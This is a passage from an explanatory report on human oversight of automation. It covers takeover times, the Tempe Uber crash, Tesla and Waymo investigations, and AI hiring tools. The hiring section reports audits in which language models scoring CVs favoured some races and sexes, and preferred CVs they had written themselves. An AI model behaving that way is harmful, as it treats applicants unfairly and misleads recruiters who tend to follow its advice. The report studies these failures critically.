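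The time budget is the time between the alert and the moment the car reaches the problem. Takeover time runs from the alert to the driver's first deliberate action, which Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, usually count as turning the wheel more than two degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than 10% of the way. The driver then needs additional time to slow down or swerve. They also cite studies in which the time drivers took to get ready to steer or brake hardly varied between situations, probably because it is largely a reflex. Hands on the wheel are therefore weak evidence that a driver has understood the scene.

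The largest set of measurements comes from *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), which pooled 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for different groups and conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. In a handful of studies, closed eyes added 1.19 seconds, and an audible alert saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual one.

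Average take-over times also don't show how long the slowest drivers take, and those drivers are the most likely to crash. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people in a simulator either read a newspaper or monitor the system. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control at 70 mph, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017). They were in no danger, so the slowest would probably have reacted faster to an obstacle.

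In other ways, the experiments probably make drivers look faster than they are. The Southampton simulator requested a takeover every 30 to 45 seconds, and Zhang and colleagues found that people were a second faster the second time they took over in an experiment. A driver whose car last needed help six months ago has not had that practice. Nearly all the studies also used simulators. Manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, cited by Liang and colleagues, show shorter averages of 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, but many of the drivers were probably testers paid to watch the road.

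### From seconds to metres

At 70 mph a car covers about 31 metres a second, so it travels 85 metres during an average takeover. It then has to brake. The total distance it needs to stop is

v × t + v² ÷ 2a,

where v is the speed, t the takeover time and a the deceleration. With hard braking of 7 metres per second squared, the second term is 70 metres, and the average driver needs 155 metres in all.

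Suppose that the car's radar detects a stationary lorry 180 metres ahead and the system alerts the driver at once, but does not brake.

| Takeover time | Distance covered before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.72 seconds (overall average) | 85 m | Stops 25 m short |
| 3.61 seconds (average when holding a device) | 113 m | Hits the lorry at about 14 mph |
| 5 seconds | 156 m | Hits the lorry at about 57 mph |
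| 7 seconds | The car reaches the lorry first | Hits the lorry at 70 mph |

The driver has to begin braking within 3.5 seconds to avoid hitting the lorry. If a bend hides the lorry until it is 100 metres away, she has about one second. She might be able to steer around it, but only if the next lane is clear.

Experimenters often give drivers seven seconds to take over, while recommendations in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed range from 5 to 15 seconds. A car can easily give 15 seconds' notice of a motorway exit that is on its map, but to give the same notice of a stopped lorry at 70 mph, it would have to detect the lorry 470 metres away. Drivers may treat a request as a false alarm if it comes much earlier than necessary.

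### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself while an operator in the driver's seat supervised. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash.

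| Seconds before impact | How the software classified the woman | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Predicted no path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Vehicle, at times unknown object | Predicted that it would stay still or continue along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Predicted that it would stay still, then that it would continue along the next lane |
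| 1.5 | Unknown object | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Identified an imminent collision and suppressed braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing the road. It also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

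Uber had programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second so that a false alarm would not cause a violent manoeuvre. The operator was supposed to act during that second, but the system did not alert her. After that, the software could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limit, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe.

The car, a Volvo, came with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system disabled it when driving the car. It did so because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes weren't designed to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so real results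 might have been worse.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, and she looked down again six seconds before the crash. She looked up about one second before the car hit the woman at 39 mph, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, since nothing had blocked the operator's view of the woman for at least 5.6 seconds before it. But the alert came only 0.2 seconds before the crash, too late for an operator who relied on it to react. About 19 minutes earlier, the same operator had taken control three seconds after an alert that the system was disengaging.

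The operator's inattention was also foreseeable. She had completed the route 73 times with the system driving, and Uber's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it rarely checked the recordings from the camera facing the operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause was her failure to monitor the road, and that Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight contributed.

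An Arizona prosecutor decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The criminal blame fell on the person in the car, although engineers and managers had made the decisions about braking, alerts and staffing.

Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history, to account for people crossing the road anywhere and to brake without the one-second delay. In Uber's own simulation, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the crash.

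### Tesla's supervised systems

Uber trained its operators for three weeks and paid them to watch, while Tesla relies on ordinary drivers to do the same job when they use Autopilot or FSD. In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, began investigating crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot had hit stopped emergency vehicles. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 to add stronger alerts and checks on drivers, though the company disagreed with NHTSA's analysis. Four months later NHTSA began reviewing whether these changes were adequate, because cars that had received them were still crashing.

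Tesla's FSD is supposed to detect when glare, fog or dust blinds the cameras and to warn the driver. In a separate investigation, which now covers 3.2 million cars, NHTSA is examining whether FSD may fail to do so "with sufficient time to respond". NHTSA has linked nine crashes to the problem, one of them fatal. Tesla updated the detection software after the fatal crash, but the update would have affected only three of the nine crashes, according to Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

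Another investigation concerns traffic violations such as running red lights. In October 2025 it covered 58 reports, including 14 crashes that had injured 23 people, according to Sina Auto's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). A driver may have little warning, because the car may already be entering the junction when she realises it won't brake for the light.

These numbers do not show that FSD is more dangerous than ordinary driving. That would require comparing crashes per mile on similar roads, and outsiders lack much of the detail. Hill and Parkinson (2026) point out in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that the federal records are redacted.

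Courts have disagreed about who is responsible. Californian juries cleared Tesla in two Autopilot cases in 2023. In August 2025 a Florida jury found the company 33% responsible for a fatal crash in 2019, in which the driver had been reaching for a phone he had dropped, and ordered it to pay about $243 million. A judge upheld the verdict in February 2026. Unlike the criminal case in Tempe, the verdict divided responsibility between the driver and Tesla, whose system had made it easy for him to look away.

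### Watching the driver

Tesla uses a camera in the cabin to check whether drivers are paying attention. Its manual warns that the monitoring does not work in poor light, or if sunglasses or a hat hide the driver's eyes. NBC News found dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026, according to Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*. In October 2026 a Tesla drove through a closed section of a Californian motorway and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving on, though investigators had not confirmed that it was active.

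Tesla's latest version, which it began releasing in November 2026, monitors drivers better when they wear hats and sunglasses, but is less strict in its faster driving modes. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces release notes that also report a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions. How much safer that makes the car depends on the driver, because

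crash rate = rate of critical errors × share of them that the driver misses.

Suppose the old version made one critical error a month and the driver missed 1% of them. The new version makes one every 25 months. If the driver now pays less attention and misses 10%, crashes become 2.5 times rarer, not 25 times. If she misses 25%, crashes are as frequent as before. Better software can make supervised driving safer, but a company cannot tell how much safer from the software's error rate alone.

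### Cars that let the driver look away

Drivers do not reliably watch a car that rarely needs them, and Level 3 systems do not require them to. Mercedes-Benz began selling one in Germany in 2022, at first for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. At that speed a car needs only about 20 metres to stop, so it can deal with most obstacles itself. Under the UN regulation for such systems, the car must handle an imminent collision without the driver. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the car normally waits at least ten seconds and then stops.

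This makes the driver's response matter more for convenience than for safety, provided the system detects its own limits. At higher speeds, the car has to detect hazards further ahead, and stopping in a lane becomes more dangerous. China has published a mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems that takes effect in July 2027. According to Digital Trends, it sets requirements for how the systems respond to hazards and calls for tests by outside organisations.

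### When the car brakes for the driver

Automatic emergency braking reverses the roles. The person drives, and the machine steps in when she reacts too slowly. Fitts's group recommended much the same arrangement, in which machines monitor people. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2016) does not classify it as driving automation, because it acts only for a moment and leaves the driver's role unchanged. She still has to steer and control her speed, so she has less opportunity to let her attention wander than someone watching a car drive itself.

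In a 2017 study of police-reported crashes, Jessica Cicchino of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which is funded by American insurers, found that cars that only warned the driver ran into the vehicle ahead 27% less often than cars without the system. Cars that also braked hit the vehicle ahead 50% less often. The study was not randomised, and people who paid extra for the system may have been more careful drivers. But that would apply to both groups of buyers, so the gap between 27% and 50% is reasonable evidence that automatic braking prevents crashes that a warning does not.

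In a 2022 study, Cicchino found that systems that detect pedestrians reduced crashes with them by about 27%, but found no reduction on unlit roads in the dark. A car that brakes hard for a false alarm may also be hit from behind. Designers can reduce this risk by making the system brake late. In Volvo's simulation of the Tempe crash, the system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked 1.1 seconds after the warning. An alert driver could have acted before the system braked, but one who needed the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds would not have acted before impact.

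### When a driver's override can prevent a crash

A driver who relies on an alert can prevent a crash only if

warning time > takeover time + time to brake or steer clear.

A car that relies on a driver to take over should allow enough time for a slow driver, since designing for the average would leave many drivers too little time. It can easily do this for a planned handover at a motorway exit. When an obstacle appears suddenly at 70 mph, there is often not enough time, so the car has to start braking before the driver responds.

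If the system does not detect its own error, the driver gets almost no warning. In Tempe, the system did not detect its error until 1.2 seconds before the crash. Only a driver who is already watching the road can help in such cases, and long stretches without errors make drivers less likely to watch. A carmaker that relies on drivers as a safeguard should therefore measure how often drivers in its own fleet catch such errors, especially drivers who have not had to intervene for months.

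## Driverless cars and the remote staff who help them

A driverless taxi has no driver who could become inattentive. Waymo, the leading American service, is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet and provides over half a million trips a week, according to Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026). Its cars are Level 4, so they have to handle their own failures, but people still help them. When the software can't interpret something on the road with confidence, it can send a question to an employee in another state.

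### What the car decides and what it asks

The driving software repeats four steps many times a second:

1. It detects what is around the car, using cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses), and classifies each object as a pedestrian, a vehicle, a traffic cone and so on.
2. It predicts where each object may move over the next few seconds.
3. It plans a path that obeys the traffic rules, avoids collisions and makes progress.
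4. It steers, brakes or accelerates.

No human approves these decisions. If the car cannot continue, for example because a sensor has failed, it has to reach a safe state by itself, usually by pulling over or stopping in its lane.

A car that can safely wait can also get remote assistance, which the SAE defines as information or advice from a person elsewhere. Staff can tell the car what its cameras are showing, direct it around an obstacle or to the kerb, and call the emergency services. They don't steer or brake, as a remote driver would. Federal crash reports put both roles in one category (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*), so outsiders often can't tell from those reports how much a person did.

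Remote assistance is limited because it is slow and usually depends on the car sending a request. A car travelling at 30 mph covers about 134 metres during a ten-second wait for an answer. If the software classifies a closed lane as open with high confidence, it does not send the staff a request.

### The crash record

The case for letting these cars drive alone is that they crash much less than people do. Waymo publishes a comparison of its cars with human drivers in the same areas, and Teoh and colleagues at an insurers' research institute made an independent one. Both comparisons leave out freeways.

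| | Waymo's figures, to June 2026 | Teoh and colleagues, 2021–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles without a human driver | 271.3 million | About 50 million |
| Crashes a person would report to the police | Not the main measure | 68% fewer |
| Crashes with an injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes with a serious injury or death | 95% fewer | Not compared separately |
| Crashes involving pedestrians | 93% fewer with an injury (7, against 93 expected) | 1 crash, too few to judge |
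| Crashes involving cyclists | 86% fewer with an injury (9, against 65 expected) | 3 crashes, too few to judge |

These differences are too large to be explained by chance. The 95% confidence interval for the 68% reduction runs from 60% to 75%. Waymo's 95% reduction in serious crashes means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the 58 as exact, the interval for that reduction is roughly 85% to 99%. A peer-reviewed paper by Waymo researchers, covering the first 56.7 million miles, had already found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, so the advantage has lasted as the fleet has grown.

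The size of Waymo's advantage over human drivers depends on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. Teoh and colleagues counted only reported crashes, across the whole urban area. Both methods are defensible, and Waymo comes out 90% better on its own figures and 76% better on those of Teoh and colleagues.

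The results also vary by city. Teoh and colleagues found 76% fewer crashes of all kinds in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but that figure is based on two crashes.

### What critics say about the comparison

The average human driver is a low standard because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept this and say that crashing less often than people do does not by itself make a service safe. The average is still the right comparison for judging whether robotaxis reduce injuries today, since they replace trips that ordinary drivers would have made, but it is too lenient for judging whether a particular crash was avoidable.

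Many driverless cars are also empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, looked at crashes involving several companies' cars and found that somebody was injured in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. The comparison covers how severe crashes are, so it doesn't explain why driverless cars have fewer of them. Waymo replies that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes that inflate them are 95% rarer than for human drivers.

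A more serious objection is that the miles come from many versions of the software. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, argues that if a fault is new, safe miles under older versions are little evidence about it. Waymo's recall over school buses, for example, covers software from August 2025 onwards. Crash statistics also leave out cars that illegally pass a school bus without hitting anyone. So although the good record is strong evidence about common crashes on city streets, it is weak evidence about rare situations.

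It also doesn't cover Waymo's competitors. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) notes that they don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates.

### Why deaths are hard to compare

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths, because it has not driven enough miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles would be enough. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the highest death rate still reasonably compatible with that record is about 3 ÷ n, by the same rule that set the limit on false matches in the police test. This equals the human rate when n is about 275 million. Human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance on average, and would cause none about one time in twenty. A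 fleet that drives 275 million miles without a death has therefore shown, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than theirs.

Waymo had driven close to 275 million miles by June 2026, but its record includes at least one death. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. The Waymo wasn't at fault, but the death still counts in a comparison with human drivers, whose rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, a fleet needs about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. Estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 34 years at five million miles a week.

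The national rate is also a poor benchmark for a city taxi because it includes motorcycles, rural roads and freeways. For now, serious injuries are the best guide.

### The school bus in Austin

American drivers usually have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025 Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. The Austin school district recorded 19 violations, including one while a student was still in the road, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025).

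Waymo's software avoids holding up priority vehicles, including school buses, according to the recall filing quoted in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*. This rule contributed to the violations because the software could classify a stopped car as being in the bus's way and make it drive on.

The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Koopman reports that Waymo refused. KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025) reports that the company had updated the software by 17 November, and that its safety chief said the cars now did better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo formally recalled 3,067 vehicles in December.

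On 12 January 2026 it happened again, this time with a person involved. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account:

1. At about 7:55 a.m. an empty Waymo approached a bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.
2. Three cars with human drivers passed the bus.
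3. The Waymo sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

Nobody was hurt. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus had human drivers, so people make this mistake too. But the Waymo had already correctly stopped, and it would probably have stayed there if the agent had said yes. The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent said no. The agent may have had a poor view or felt pressure to answer quickly.

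The system also relied too heavily on a "no" from the agent. If the agent wrongly says that the signals are off, the car may hit a child, whereas wrongly saying that they are on only makes the car wait a little longer than necessary. The software could have let the agent extend the stop but not end it while the car's sensors still detected a stop arm.

In November 2026 NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, because most incidents happened after Waymo said the repair was complete. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and a citation requires somebody to record the offence. Austin found so many violations partly because its buses carry cameras, while reports from Atlanta depended on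 witnesses.

Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's record around school buses was perhaps ten times worse than human drivers' record, which contradicts the company's claim. Settling the matter would require counting how many stopped buses each group encountered and how many it passed.

### Closed lanes and flooded roads

On 18 May 2026, seven Waymos drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Unlike the school-bus car, which sent a question to remote staff and got a wrong answer, these cars seem to have driven on without recognising that they should stop. Waymo paused its freeway service and recalled all 3,871 of its vehicles. According to the recall filing, as quoted by Freedom Bunker, the cars might enter roadworks because they failed to recognise them or were "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards".

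Elliot Slade, a passenger, told CBS News that his car sped up among the warning lights and signs (*California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). A passenger can see such an error but has no steering wheel or brake to use.

Waymo updated the software and returned to freeways in July. On 5 November three of its cars drove into a closed section of US Highway 101. The next day another tried to get past police vehicles holding back traffic in San Francisco, and several officers had to block it with their cars. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard".

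California's ban stops Waymo from running cars without a human driver on freeways, but not on ordinary streets. Some reports give the impression that it covers all of Waymo's freeway testing in the state. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the company also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, where California has no authority, but continues to test on freeways with trained staff behind the wheel. The ban has no end date. Before it can be lifted, Waymo must show that its cars can handle roadworks and emergency vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

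Flooding caused a similar failure. Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas in May 2026 because cars were entering flooded streets, and it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles over the fault. Flat water can look like a road, and its surface doesn't show how deep it is. If a car can't determine whether water is shallow, it should stop before entering, because it may not be able to stop safely afterwards.

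### When stopping causes harm

Whether a driverless car can stop safely depends on where and when it stops. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic lights across much of the city, and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop and had passed more than 7,000 dead lights that day. But the cars sometimes sent staff requests for confirmation, and so many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed.

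If 1,000 cars each ask remote staff one question an hour and each answer takes 15 seconds, five people can handle the work. If a blackout makes each car ask every five minutes, the company needs 50. A team of ten, twice what an ordinary day requires, would answer 2,400 questions in the first hour and leave 9,600 waiting. Staffing that is ample on an ordinary day can therefore fail in an emergency, because the same event confuses every car. The stationary cars may then block fire engines and ambulances.

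The most damaging failure involved Cruise, a company owned by General Motors. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor bump, but here it injured her further.

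California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. Cruise recalled its cars to make them stay still after such a crash. It later admitted submitting a false report to federal investigators, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The cover-up probably did as much as the crash to end the service, because regulators who rely on a company's reports have to be able to trust them.

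### Children and dark-skinned pedestrians

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl who had run out between stopped vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, California. The car was travelling at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone and braked before it hit her. She had minor injuries. No remote agent could have helped before the crash, and NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) mentions one only afterwards, calling the emergency services and later directing the car to the kerb.

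Waymo said that its car had slowed to under 6 mph when it hit the child, and that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph, according to its model. The model tests how quickly a driver brakes, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly to begin with. Even with instant, hard braking, a car needs about 4 metres to stop from 17 mph and 1.4 metres from 10 mph. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) rightly examines whether the car was cautious enough for a place full of children at drop-off time.

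There is good evidence that pedestrian-detection software can be worse at spotting children than adults. *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) reported this for earlier systems. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight research detectors on 8,311 street pictures. On average, they missed 44% of children and 24% of adults, rising to 63% and 38% at night. Even one of the best detectors overall missed 27% of children, compared with 5% of adults. Detectors probably miss more children because children are smaller and take up fewer pixels.

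By contrast, the detectors missed similar shares of dark-skinned and light-skinned pedestrians (29.7% and 30.2%), and the difference could be due to chance. Some earlier research found that detectors were worse at detecting people with darker skin, but it used a single dataset and two detectors. Li and colleagues also took their skin-tone labels from one dataset, with 789 dark-skinned pedestrians, so there could still be a moderate bias in some conditions. At night, the detectors missed women slightly more often than men (37% against 33%).

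None of these detectors is Waymo's. They examined single camera images, while a Waymo car also has lidar and radar and sees the same person many times as it approaches. Waymo's low rate of pedestrian injuries suggests that its cars miss far fewer people than these detectors do. But its published totals do not separate children from adults, and a company that wants to let cars drive alone past schools should publish figures for each group.

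### The rules on remote staff and emergency access

California's Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, has required driverless cars since July 2026 to have a two-way voice link through which emergency crews can reach a remote person. Officials can also order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must relay this to its fleet within two minutes. Rules the DMV adopted in April 2026 let police cite a company for its cars' traffic offences and let the department restrict part of a service, as it did with freeways. The voice link is more useful beside a stationary car than on a freeway. The highway patrol said it had no communication with Waymo during the November incident.

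Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires self-driving cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, which is a higher standard than the average driver meets. If nobody on board is responsible for the car, a licensed operator must oversee its journeys, though the Act leaves much of the detail to later regulations. Before ministers permit a driverless passenger service, they must consult the emergency services in the areas it would substantially affect. In 2025 the government planned to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027.

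German law is the most precise about what the remote person does. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, each driverless car needs a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the driving system off and approve manoeuvres. If the car can continue only by breaking a traffic rule, such as crossing a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry, it must propose a manoeuvre and wait for approval. If the supervisor orders something that would endanger people, the car must not carry out the order and must come to a safe stop.

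The car's ability to refuse guidance from remote staff is a sensible safeguard against a repeat of the Austin case. It would work only if the software treated driving past a school bus's stop arm as dangerous even when no child was in view.

### Which decisions need a human answer

| Situation | What should decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| School bus with its signals on, cones across a lane, police holding back traffic | A software rule that keeps the car back | The right action is already known, and waiting costs little |
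| Children near a school | A software rule that lowers the speed | Nobody can answer in time |
| Dead traffic lights | A software rule to treat the junction as a four-way stop | Hundreds of cars may meet the problem at once |
| Water of unknown depth, failed sensors | A safe stop before the danger | Continuing could do harm that nobody can undo |
| A collision with a person | A safe stop, with no movement until someone has checked | The sensors may not show who is under the car |
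| An officer's unusual hand signals, a lorry blocking the road | A human answer | The car can wait, and the answer depends on what people intend |

Answers from remote staff work best when the car has already stopped and no general rule covers the situation. Even then, the software should keep checking for people in the car's path after it receives an answer.

A software rule helps only if the car recognises the situation it applies to. Waymo's cars had instructions for school buses and roadworks but still broke them after two recalls. When the software keeps missing a hazard, the company or the regulator has to stop the cars from driving where or when it occurs, as California did with freeways and as Austin's schools asked Waymo to do during the school run.

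## Hiring, rating and dismissing workers

Unlike a driverless car, which may have only a second to react, an employer can nearly always wait a day before rejecting an applicant or dismissing a worker. Software makes many of these decisions anyway. More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to a Reuters figure in WSOC-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Ride-hailing and delivery platforms also use software to assign work, set pay and block the accounts of workers it flags for fraud.

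Employers can check part of each decision afterwards, but some of the errors leave no record.

| Decision | What the software does | What the employer can check later | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening applicants | Scores, ranks or rejects them | How the people it hired perform | How the people it rejected would have performed |
| Allocating shifts and pay | Offers a job to a worker at a price | Who got the work and what they earned | What they would have earned under another rule |
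| Scoring performance | Combines ratings, speed and attendance | Whether the underlying records are correct | Useful work that nobody counts, such as helping a colleague |
| Suspending accounts | Blocks workers over suspected fraud or low ratings | Whether the evidence holds up, if someone investigates | Honest workers who leave without appealing |

### Why screening errors go unrecorded

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, describe a typical screening system:

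1. Software extracts skills and experience from each CV, and requirements from the job description.
2. It converts both into lists of numbers, much as CLIP does with pictures and captions.
3. It measures how similar the lists are, or asks a language model for a score.
4. It ranks the applicants and produces a shortlist.
5. A recruiter makes the final decision.

If the recruiter reads only the shortlist, the software has acted alone on everyone else.

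Suppose 1,000 people apply for a company's customer-service jobs and 200 of them would do well. The company's software picks 100 people, including 60 of the good ones, and the company hires them all. The success rate is 60%, three times what the company would get by choosing at random, so it concludes that the software works. But it never learns which of the rejected applicants would have done well, so it cannot tell whether most of those 140 people were over 50.

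The company could interview 50 of the 900 rejected applicants, chosen at random. About eight of the 50 would be good. Interviews are an imperfect test of who would do well, and they take up time the software was supposed to save, but without such a sample the company can't estimate how many good applicants it rejected.

### How the scores go wrong

Software trained on an employer's past decisions learns to predict whom its managers would have chosen, so it also learns any prejudice they had. Amazon dropped a tool for ranking applicants after finding that it favoured men (Duffy, 2025, *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech*). Deleting applicants' sex or race from the data may not help, because other details carry the same information. Postcodes are one example (Narayanan, 2025, *Designing for Ethical AI*). Gaps in employment can similarly indicate illness or disability.

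Good work is also hard to measure, so software often scores something easier. A call centre can count calls per hour but may not know whether it solved the callers' problems. Workers then change how they work to raise their scores. In Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026), some platform workers report that ratings and bonuses pushed them to accept orders for unsafe work.

The data used for these decisions often lacks context too. Uber's systems suspended some drivers for taking detours that seemed intended to inflate the fare. A location record shows a detour but not the reason for it, such as a passenger asking to stop at a chemist.

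A human manager who supplies missing context can steer an AI system's decision. At Andon Market, an experimental shop in San Francisco with an AI manager called Luna, an employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy but lost track of it until staff at Andon Labs, which owns the shop, told it to search its records. According to Business2Community's *AI-Informed Dismissal*, Luna first recommended a formal warning. It recommended dismissal after a human manager described earlier conversations with the employee and asked whether the employee was still a good fit. Staff then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Andon Labs announced in August 2026 that an AI boss had fired someone, although the manager's question had hinted at dismissal before Luna recommended it.

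The last problem is that employers who use the same software can repeat the same error. Suppose that ten employers each have a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a good applicant. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject her is about one in ten million. If all ten use the same software with the same settings, they make the same errors, and the chance is 20%. Real employers fall somewhere in between, since they can configure the software differently. Workday, a company that sells recruitment software, told a court that employers had rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its system in under five years, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights.

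### Audits of hiring models

Auditors usually give a model CVs that differ only in the applicant's name, so that a consistent difference in scores must come from the name. In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had five language models score about 361,000 CVs. The models scored women higher than similar men, but Black men lower than similar White men. At a typical cut-off, these differences would change an applicant's chance of being hired by about 1 to 3 percentage points.

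Karvonen and Marks found a different bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings* (2025), with models favouring Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Interview rates differed by up to 12% when the instructions included realistic details, such as a description of the company's culture and a demand to accept only the top 10%. An employer therefore can't assume which group a model will favour. Telling the models to avoid discrimination worked with simple instructions but failed with the realistic ones.

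Some hiring biases are unrelated to race or sex. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025), Xu, Li and Jiang found that language models preferred CVs they had written themselves. In simulations, applicants who wrote their CVs with the same model the employer used were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own.

Narayanan examined eight tools that let people without data-science training build prediction models, such as models for screening CVs. Only a few showed warnings about bias, and most gave users no meaningful way to override or adjust the fairness settings. An HR department could therefore build a biased model without noticing.

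All these audits tested models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may have smaller biases or different ones.

### Do recruiters catch the bias?

In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose among equally qualified applicants of different races for 16 occupations. Participants who received no AI advice, or neutral advice, chose every racial group at equal rates. When the simulated AI's advice favoured one group, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time.

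Professionals might not do better than these participants, who were not recruiters. Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany on hiring and lending decisions and found that the professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one designed to be fair.

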